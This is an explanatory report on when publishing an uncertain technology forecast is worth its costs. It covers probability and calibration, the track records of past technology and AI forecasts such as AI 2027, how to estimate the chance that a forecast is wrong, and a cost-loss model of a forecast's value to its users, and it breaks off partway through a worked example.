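# When Is Publishing an Uncertain Technology Forecast Worth Its Costs?

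## What publishing a technology forecast involves

A technology forecast is a statement about when a technology will arrive or what it will be able to do. Companies make forecasts to decide what to build, and governments make them to decide what to fund or regulate. In recent years, researchers, expert panels and forecasting websites have made many forecasts about artificial intelligence. Technology forecasts usually concern events that have never happened before, so errors are normal. Forecasters who know this still have to decide whether to publish.

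Many of these forecasts are timelines, which estimate when a stated milestone will be reached. Others are scenarios, which describe one possible course of events in detail. A scenario can be plausible as a whole even if most of its details are unlikely, because each added detail is another thing that has to come true.

Forecasts are more useful when they come with probabilities. A pundit who writes that something "may" happen cannot be wrong, and readers cannot tell how likely the pundit thinks it is. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* cites a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which most readings of "a real possibility" ranged from about 20% to 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives numbers instead. The institute asked a panel of AI experts when most of the panel would agree that artificial general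 intelligence exists, meaning commercially available AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (80% times 50%).

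### A small distribution over arrival years

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster spreads 100% over the possible arrival dates of some milestone like this (the numbers are invented):

| Arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 72% |
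| 2036–2050 | 15% (1% a year) | 87% |
| After 2050, or never | 13% | |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, falls late in 2030. The median is later because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, and this long tail shifts the median but not the mode. A journalist who wants one number may well print 2028, though the forecaster thinks it 72% likely that 2028 will end without the milestone. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 and the main case later in this report, also took its year from a mode. The median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time.

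The median also moves later as time passes without the milestone. If 2028 ends without it and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the 28 points on 2027 and 2028 drop out, leaving 72. Counting from 2029, the total reaches half of that, 36 points, at the end of 2033. The forecaster then announces a median about three years later than before, without having changed any view about how the technology develops.

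### What "wrong" means for a probability

Someone who gives an event a 30% chance expects it not to happen. Neither outcome refutes the forecast, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

A single outcome provides a little evidence. Suppose Ana gives an event a 30% chance and Ben gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, Ana had put 70% on what occurred and Ben 90%, so the odds between them shift only slightly in Ben's favour, by 9 to 7. If it happens, they shift by 3 to 1 in Ana's favour. A single outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

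The public tends to grade forecasts differently, looking only at which side of 50% they lay on. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain and the day is dry, people call it wrong. Brogan (2022) describes this habit, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, in *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More*. Two biases covered in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) probably contribute to it. Outcome bias leads people to rate the same decision as worse when it happens to end badly, and hindsight bias leads them to raise their estimate of how likely an outcome was after learning that it occurred.

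People can act sensibly on a probability before the event. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes an experiment in which people made few errors in deciding whether to post a wind advisory when they were given the probability that the wind would exceed the limit. The trouble seems to start afterwards, when people know the outcome and judge the forecaster, so innumeracy is probably not the full explanation.

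A forecast can also be wrong in several ways, the simplest of which is an error of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Some forecasters had expected the problem to stand until 2035, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. How badly they did depends on the probability they gave to 2026. A median of 2035 with 10% on 2026 is a far better forecast than the same median with 0.1% on 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested a month before the release that humans and AI might manage a proof by 2050, and the 2026 proof is consistent with that.

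A forecaster can also be right about the date and wrong about what arrives. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without such a force. Whether "AI settles Navier–Stokes in 2026" would have been a correct forecast depends on which version it meant, which the forecaster probably never specified.

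Careful wording helps, but it has drawbacks. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Before either proof, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the seven, or substantially help to. The experts' median was 20.4% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Dan Mayland, a forecaster with a strong tournament record, gave only 2% for 2027. He explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he went so low because the question defined "solved" as accepted by the Clay Institute, whose rules require a wait of two years after publication.

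Unless the Clay Institute changes those rules, Mayland's 2% will score very well, but anyone who read it as a 2% chance of AI solving such a problem by 2027 was badly misinformed. The institute has not decided whether to pay for the Riemann proof, and its president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), has a median forecast of December 2035. It requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge steered the Riemann work himself, so that proof would be hard to count toward the Metaculus question.

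Bad calibration is a different kind of fault because no single forecast can have it. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 30% of the events given a 30% probability should occur. Checking this takes many forecasts and, for technologies, a long wait. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) explains that milestones reached early enter the record at once, while those that come late are not in it yet, so for years even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks too cautious. Of the 2,018 settled Metaculus questions Lehmann examined, only 35 were scheduled to end after the date of data collection, but including them made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent at a given forecast probability. Lehmann recommends publishing a probability for each year, as in the table above, so that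 readers can check the years that have passed without waiting for the rest.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the wider statistical point that even ideal forecasts will look biased if someone selects them by their outcome. This objection applies to the Riemann forecasts, since people looked them up because the proof had come, and few look up forecasts for problems that are still open. The forecast dates were wrong, but this alone doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

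In the study of warnings, a false alarm is a forecast of an event that doesn't happen, and a miss is an event that happens without being forecast. When a forecast gives a probability, whether it results in a false alarm or a miss depends on the user. Each user has a cost-loss threshold, the probability above which preparing is worthwhile, which equals the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent. At a forecast of 30%, a user with a threshold of 10% prepares and one with a threshold of 50% doesn't. The first user has a false alarm if the event doesn't happen, and the second has a miss if it does.

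### The options, the people affected and the test

Publication is not a yes-or-no matter. The forecaster has at least these options:

- Silence: the forecast goes into a drawer and nobody acts on it.
- Private use: the forecaster, or the forecaster's employer, plans by it and tells no one else. A good deal of business forecasting works like this.
- A limited audience, such as officials, subscribers or a circle of colleagues.
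- Full publication, for anyone to read, quote and misquote.

For people who need to act on a forecast, delaying it can have the same effect as not publishing it. For *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) interviewed a public health researcher whose partners in the health service did not allow the release of flu forecasts in real time. The researcher's team published them in academic papers after the season. Other scientists could learn from the papers, but they came too late to help anyone prepare for that winter's flu.

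Users are the people who might decide something differently because of the forecast. The value of information is how much better off they expect to be with the forecast than without it. The forecaster stands to gain attention and useful criticism but also risks a credibility cost, which is the value lost when people judge one forecast wrong and so rely less on later ones. Other forecasters may lose credibility too. A business professor whom Rostami-Tabar and colleagues interviewed complained that people dismiss reliable forecasts along with the bad ones, all "tarred with the same brush".

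Publishing a forecast also makes it available to rivals. An armed group can choose a target using the same forecast of where refugees will gather that an aid agency uses to send food. This risk of harm from spreading true information is called an information hazard, and a more accurate forecast makes it worse.

A forecast also affects the public, most of whom never read it, through what others do in response. If consumers and firms cut their spending because economists forecast a recession, they help cause the recession, and the forecast is self-fulfilling. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely, as when a party's supporters stay home because polls show it winning comfortably.

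To weigh all this, compare two worlds, one in which the forecaster publishes and one in which the forecaster does not:

*Net value of publishing = expected outcome for everyone affected if the forecaster publishes − expected outcome for the same people if the forecaster does not*

Philosophers would call this a comparative account of harm. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues also describe an absolute account, on which distress or injury counts as harm whatever would have happened otherwise. The absolute account is little help to a person choosing between two courses of action, though it may be the right way to think about some wrongs.

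Damage that would have happened anyway does not count against publishing. If a competent colleague is about to publish much the same forecast next month, most of the benefit and harm would happen anyway, and publishing now only brings them forward by a month. A forecaster considering a limited release should compare it with both silence and full publication.

When no forecast is published, people still plan around whatever they believed before, which may be worse than an uncertain forecast. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues themselves write that giving up forecasting would not remove risk and "would only make us blind to it".

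The forecaster also has to judge whether publishing is worth its costs using what is known at the time. Whether a reasonable forecast ends in disaster is partly luck, and courts have not always taken that into account. After the earthquake at L'Aquila, an Italian court convicted scientists over their assessment of the risk beforehand, though most of the convictions were later overturned on appeal.

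### What forecasters themselves report

Rostami-Tabar and colleagues set out to list the harms that forecasts can cause, especially when published. They conducted 21 online interviews of 40 to 65 minutes each, with five academics and sixteen practitioners in fields such as retail, public health, humanitarian work, software and government. They chose interviewees for how much they were likely to know (purposive sampling) and did not seek a representative sample.

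They then analysed the transcripts twice. First, they gave the language model Claude 2.1 Microsoft's list of technology harms and asked it to find harms in the interviews, sort them under Microsoft's headings and propose its own categories. They checked the model's categories and quotations by hand. Separately, the first author coded the same transcripts, starting from the same headings, and the team merged the results.

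They report four kinds of harm:

- risk of injury, which includes emotional distress and damage to reputation as well as physical injury
- denial of consequential services, for instance when a poor forecast sends aid to the wrong place or leaves a firm with billions of dollars of idle servers
- infringement on human rights, as when a government uses a forecast of protests to suppress them
- erosion of social and democratic structures, through misinformation or the effect of polls on voters

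These four headings are Microsoft's. Both analyses started from them, so it is only weak evidence that forecasting harms really divide this way when the harms fit. The team's second scheme is more useful for deciding about publication. It classifies harms by the forecaster's intention and the forecast's accuracy, and it has examples for every combination, including harm from accurate, well-meant forecasts. For example, an accurate forecast of an illness that no one can prevent can spoil a patient's last good years.

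The most telling comments on reputation came from an interviewee who led work on emerging technologies in a government and named two risks. The first is being wrong. The interviewee gave the example of a book by Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, which, as the interviewee remembered it, played down the chance of another recession and was still in the shops during the crash of 2008. The second is being blamed for a correct forecast, because "people might accuse you of having caused the thing to happen".

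Forecasters who publish can be blamed whatever happens, while those who stay silent mostly escape blame. This gives forecasters a personal reason not to publish, even when publishing would help others. Being honest about uncertainty only partly protects them. Sound flu forecasts have a wide range early in the season, and some health officials feared that the public would take this as an admission that officials did not know what was going on.

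These interviews can't show how often forecasts cause harm, because the interviewers asked for examples of harm and nobody counted the forecasts that did none. How often a kind of harm comes up also depends on who was interviewed. Six of the 21 interviewees worked in retail, supply chains or demand planning, so waste and unsold stock come up a lot. Some of the examples were second-hand. One interviewee recalled that Italian forecasters had gone to jail for missing an earthquake, but admitted to having forgotten the details.

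The researchers also considered only forecasts that extend a series of past observations, such as sales or infections. A forecast of a machine that does not exist yet has no such series to extend. Even their remark that known cases of deliberate harm are rare is based on what 21 people had heard of and were willing to share.

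## How to estimate the chance that the forecast is wrong

A forecaster can make a first estimate of the chance of error from how often past forecasts failed. A few researchers have measured this by collecting old forecasts, including forgotten ones, and checking each against what happened. The forecaster then has to adjust the estimate for the subject, the amount of detail in the forecast, and the possibility that the model behind it is wrong.

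### The record of past technology forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues checked old technology forecasts against later events in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They verified 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon before or after the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) that about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking eleven or more years ahead.

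Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall. But experts were the most likely to name events that eventually happened, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are better for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but the data did not show why.

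One member of that team later ran a similar study of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 checkable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead, and managed to verify 435. They covered populations, economies and energy as well as technology. Under the same 30% rule, 35% succeeded (37% of the technology forecasts). The rates by method, leaving out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, were:

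| Method | Forecasts verified | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the 16% may reflect that report more than experts in general.

This time the success rate barely changed with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty, and 36% beyond that. The scoring rule is probably part of the reason, because the window for success grows from six years wide for a ten-year forecast to eighteen for a thirty-year one. Equal success rates therefore still mean larger errors, in years, for longer forecasts.

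Both studies report that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but this covers only events that happened, because nobody can measure the timing error of an event that hasn't. By Mullins's figures, about 57% of the 435 forecast events had happened by the time of the study, 35% inside the forecast window and 22% outside it. The other 43% had not happened. If the 22% split evenly between early and late, about 11% of the events happened before the window opened, while 54% had not happened when it closed (the 11% that came late plus the 43%). A forecaster with no other information should therefore expect the window to close before the event happens far more often than the event to happen before the window opens.

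Mullins also compared the methods with random guessing, which would succeed about 21% of the time, and concluded that all of them beat it. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Expert opinion scored 17%, and the test could only detect whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, so it couldn't show that any method was better.

### How vague wording and survival distort the counts

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, found it hard to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he calls the study's random-guess baseline unconvincing and lists other problems that affect nearly all such studies. Old forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Many forecasts are also too vague to grade. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable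 weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 could be true or false depending on what counts as reliable.

Researchers can either drop vague forecasts, which means grading only the more careful forecasters, or interpret them. Mullins's team needed at least moderate interpretation for 41% of the forecasts they verified. One forecast from 1964 was that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka had fitted that description since 1942, so the team assumed they were misreading the forecast.

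The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the quality of the forecasts. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. They excluded vague statements and removed the caveats from the rest, so that "possible, if research goes well" became a plain prediction. Ten senior US Army scientists then graded them. A technology counted as having arrived if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use, and the graders could give partial credit. In the published version, Kott and Perconti reported an average accuracy of 0.76, more than five times the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons. Removing the caveats made the forecasts bolder than the originals, which should have lowered the score. The lenient definition of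 arrival, with no penalty for technologies that came early, probably raised it by more.

Missing records also distort the counts. A study can count a forecast only if someone kept it and someone else can find out what happened. Mullins's team could not verify 43% of their checkable forecasts, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if all of those failed, to 63%, if all of them succeeded. It may well be harder to document that something never happened than that it did, which would put the true rate in the lower part of that range. According to New Space Economy, an earlier extension of the first study verified only 1,055 of 2,092 checkable forecasts.

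Selection bias is worse outside formal studies, because people quote the forecasts that came true. Newspapers in 2014 celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for that year, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had counted the hits and misses. Futurists who grade themselves also report high accuracy. Andy Hines, who collects such figures, lists about 67% for himself and his colleagues and 78% "dead on" for Ray Kurzweil. Independent graders tend to be harsher. For Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication.

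For a forecast ten or more years ahead, a success rate of about a third is a reasonable starting estimate, though the right figure could easily be half that.

### Recent forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI have a shorter record, but more of them included numbers. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the 421 responses. The first five rows of the table are benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

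| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
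| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were nearly exact. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-Bench and underestimated it on OSWorld and Cybench. They overestimated public concern about threefold. They also underestimated revenue by almost half, even though most of them expected fast progress and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but many forecasters also assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, when it grew about 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, threefold growth would have given only $19.2 billion.

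The median of a group's forecasts can be good even when many of the individual forecasts are bad. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 by giving ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. Readers could choose very wide ranges, but most chose narrow ones. One question asked what share of the entrants in a major programming contest the best AI would beat. No possible answer fell inside more than half of the ranges, so Carlini could tell years before the outcome that many readers were overconfident. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

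*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions. Four questions covered AI progress on three language model benchmarks and whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On these, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. For the olympiad question alone, the probabilities were 8.6% and 2.3%.

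These four surprises should count as fewer than four independent ones, since faster progress in language models probably explains them all. The olympiad question may also exaggerate the error because of the bias towards early arrivals that Lehmann described.

In the same tournament, forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, which advanced more slowly than they expected. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median expert also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they captured 0.01 million. Forecasters therefore do not always underestimate how soon technology will arrive.

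The Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey of April and May 2026, which the previous section used for its dates, provides another example. The evaluator METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which here means how long a skilled human would need to do the software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the institute's data, more than four-fifths of the rise expected by December had occurred in less than three weeks.

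Recent forecasts mostly underestimated AI capability and revenue. Forecasts of public opinion erred in the other direction, and the record covers only a few years. A forecaster therefore has reason to shift some probability towards earlier dates for AI capabilities, but not to assume that every forecast about AI's effects is too cautious.

Forecasters can also compare themselves with the tournament's participants. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that did not happen. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Asking several people for independent estimates before publishing takes little effort and seems to help more than expertise does.

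### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. People often cite it as a reason to trust his later forecasts. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Many of the main developments in Kokotajlo's forecast happened. He predicted that AI revenue and excitement would grow through 2023, and that companies would spend over $100 million to train a model. He expected that by 2025 developers would care more about having models work longer before answering than about making them bigger. The models would work in "bureaucracies", calling on and checking each other, which developers now call agent frameworks. He also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant, and he still thinks that was right.

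The errors were of several kinds:

- He put the US–Chinese fight over chips in 2024, and it began in 2022.
- He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but new factories ran late and the shortage got worse.
- He thought hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026, and now puts the number in the billions.
- He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split Americans into separate internets, which did not happen.
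- He was right that AI agents would arrive in 2025 but wrong about how. In the story, developers train language models on games such as Diplomacy. In reality they used mathematics, programming and web research.

This is an impressive result for a five-year forecast in a fast-moving field, but it is weak evidence about the next forecast. The grading was a friendly conversation with the author, who said that some predictions were not quantitative enough to judge and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. The correct predictions are also not independent, since most of them follow from one correct idea, that language models would keep improving and companies would build on them.

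How many others tried also matters. Suppose that 100 people write scenarios like this (the numbers are invented). Five of them are skilled and have a 50% chance of doing this well, while the other 95 have a 5% chance. On average, 2.5 skilled writers and 4.75 lucky ones will succeed. A reader who reads one of the successful scenarios should raise the probability that its author is skilled from 5% to about 34%. That is a large increase, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

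Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 record should count for "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He thinks AI 2027 was easier than the 2021 forecast because it covered fewer years, but harder because it involved predicting more technological changes.

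### The arithmetic of detail

Kokotajlo also pointed out that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few separate claims. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each claim would need a probability of about 93% for there to be an even chance that all ten are true.

The forecaster in this example should expect two of the ten claims to be false on average, and there is a 68% chance that at least eight will be true. If critics find two false details, that does not mean the forecaster is doing badly.

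Claims in a real scenario are seldom independent. Suppose AI progress has an 80% chance of staying fast and a 20% chance of slowing. Each of ten claims has a 95% chance of being true if progress stays fast and a 20% chance if it slows. Each claim still has an 80% chance overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the chance that all ten are true is about 48%, compared with 11% if they were independent. The chance that no more than three are true is about 18%, compared with under 0.1%. A forecaster who treats claims with a shared cause as independent will therefore underestimate both the chance that all of them are true and the chance that most are false.

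If each claim depends on the one before it, the forecaster should estimate how likely each is given that the earlier ones have come true. Ten such estimates of 80% again give a joint probability of 11%. But the scenario's main event can be much more likely than that if it could come about in other ways, just as AI agents arrived without Diplomacy. The forecaster should therefore decide which claims users will act on and estimate the probability of those alone.

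Kokotajlo says that writing out each step in detail sometimes shows that a future is more or less plausible than it seemed. But the detail shouldn't raise anyone's confidence merely because the story reads well.

### Error in the model itself

Forecasters often get their ranges from a simulation. They choose a model, for example one in which the length of tasks AI can do doubles at a steady rate until it reaches some threshold. They give each input a range, such as a doubling time of four to eight months. A computer then draws a value from each range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 80% of the dates becomes the 80% range.

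That range covers only uncertainty about the inputs. Every run assumes that the doubling rate is steady and that the threshold is the right one. If the rate changes, or if the test doesn't measure what matters, the true date may fall outside the results of every run. Increasing the number of runs from a thousand to a million would smooth the edges of the range but wouldn't make these assumptions any more likely to be true.

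Such failures are common. New Space Economy, drawing on an earlier review, reports that Americans who forecast energy use between 1950 and 1980 often left too little room for surprises outside their models, such as the efficiency gains that followed the oil embargoes of the 1970s. In 2025, people who projected that AI revenue would double or triple each year had a sensible model, but revenue grew faster than they projected.

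The most direct way to find out how much to widen a range is to run the same method on older data, for instance by forecasting 2023 using only data available in 2020. If only five of ten past 80% ranges contained the outcome, the forecaster should either call the next one a 50% range or widen it by as much as the past ranges would have needed for eight of them to contain the outcome.

Another way is to build a second model on different evidence. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, at first used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers. It has since changed the model and its evidence, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates. Such agreement is reassuring as long as the two versions don't share a wrong assumption.

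A forecaster's own revisions also help show how likely the forecast is to be wrong. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026). If a forecaster's central estimate moves outside the range they gave a year earlier, that range was probably too narrow.

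The forecaster can quantify this widening by mixing the simulation with a broader guess. Suppose the distribution in the previous section's table came from a simulation, and the forecaster wants to publish the claim that the milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2035. The simulation gives a 10% chance of arrival before that window, 62% within it and 28% later or never. The forecaster has 70% confidence in the model's structure. For the other 30%, they use a rough judgement of 20% before the window, 30% within it and 50% later or never, which puts more weight on early arrival because of the recent record on AI. The chance of arrival within the window becomes 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 30%, or about 52%. The chance of earlier arrival rises to 13%, and the chance of later arrival or none rises to about 35%.

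### From the record to three probabilities

A forecast can be wrong in timing or in kind. It is too early if its window closes before the milestone arrives, and too late if the milestone arrives before the window opens. It is wrong in kind if what arrives differs so much from the description that preparations based on the description do not suit it.

The State of AI Report's *Predictions*, which grades the report's own yearly forecasts, has examples of two of these. A 2023 forecast that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year was marked as a miss, then came true later. *Predictions* says that another forecast, about Apple and on-device AI, picked the right trend but the wrong company. Someone who had planned around the first forecast only needed to wait, but betting on Apple would have been the wrong plan.

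A forecaster can estimate the three probabilities as follows:

1. Write down the milestone, the window and who will decide whether it has arrived. Ask a few colleagues what would count. If they disagree, reword it. In the AI Digest survey, one question had no answer because OpenAI dropped the risk category it asked about.
2. Find the closest record, such as a third for forecasts of ten years or more and somewhat under 40% for shorter ones. Go higher if the forecast extends a measured trend, and lower if it is mainly opinion.
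3. Spread the probability over arrival dates and mix in a broader guess for model error.
4. List the ways in which something else could arrive instead, or in which the milestone could arrive without the effects that users care about, and give them a total probability. This is the chance of being wrong in kind.
5. Multiply the figures from step 3 by the probability that is left.
6. Compare the result with the record, with a simple extension of the trend and with other people's independent estimates. If it is far from all of them, look for the reason before publishing.

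With a 15% chance of being wrong in kind (again an invented figure), the example comes out like this:

| Result for a window of 2028–2035 | Simulation alone | With model error | With error in kind as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast too late: arrival before 2028 | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| Forecast right | 62% | 52% | 45% |
| Forecast too early: later arrival or none | 28% | 35% | 29% |
| Wrong in kind | not counted | not counted | 15% |

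The estimated chance of error has risen from 38% to 55%. It may still be too low, because Fye and colleagues' short-range forecasts succeeded less than 45% of the time. But it may also be too high, because an eight-year window is far wider than their rule would allow for a milestone a few years away.

The 70% confidence in the model is a judgement, and another forecaster might choose 50% or 90%. The chance of being right would then be 39% or 50%, both well below the simulation's 62%.

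## How to calculate what the forecast is worth to its users

A forecast with a 55% chance of being wrong can still be worth publishing. Road crews are right to spread salt on many nights when no ice forms, because salt costs much less than crashes. A forecast's value depends on which decisions it changes and how much better they turn out.

### The value of information

In 1966, Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, showed how to calculate the value of information. A forecast's value is how well the user can expect to do with it, minus how well they can expect to do without it. Without the forecast, the user makes the best choice they can with what they already know. With it, they make the best choice after hearing whichever forecast comes out, so the expected result is an average over the possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is.

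A forecast is worth nothing to a user who would make the same choice after every possible forecast. For example, news about a company, however accurate, is worth nothing to a shareholder who would keep the shares anyway. The value of a perfect forecast is the most that any real forecast can be worth.

In this calculation, a forecast never has negative value for a user who knows how reliable it is, because that user can always ignore it. Users lose only when they trust a forecast more than its reliability justifies.

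### When preparing pays

Weather forecasters use a simple version of this calculation called the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* dates to the early twentieth century. Scientists at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began using it in the late 1990s for their ensemble forecasts, which are made by running a weather model many times to get probabilities. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* reports that many users found the scores for these forecasts hard to understand and did not see how to make practical decisions from a range of possibilities.

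In the model, a user faces an event that would cause a loss *L*, and can prevent the loss by spending *C* beforehand. The event has probability *p*. A user who prepares pays *C* whether or not the event comes. A user who doesn't prepare loses *L* if it comes and nothing otherwise, which averages *p* × *L*. Preparing is cheaper when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, so:

*Prepare when p > C / L*

Richardson lists thresholds from the few studies that have estimated them: 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for orchards, 1–12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. A raisin grower who acts on a 4% chance of rain is making a good decision because 4% is above the threshold, even though it will stay dry 96 times in 100.

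Instead of measuring costs in money, users can rate each outcome by how much they want to avoid it, and the same rule follows. Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse, meaning they would rather pay a little more on average than risk a very large loss. These users should prepare even at some probabilities below *C* / *L*.

### A forecast that is usually wrong and still useful

In this invented example, preparing costs 10 and fully prevents a loss of 100, so the threshold is 10%. The event has a 5% chance, so without a forecast the user doesn't prepare and has an expected cost of 5.

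Now a forecaster says "soon" in 80% of the worlds where the event is coming (the hit rate) and in 20% of the worlds where it isn't (the false-alarm rate). In 100 such worlds:

| | Event comes | Event does not come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster says "soon" | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Forecaster does not | 1 | 76 | 77 |

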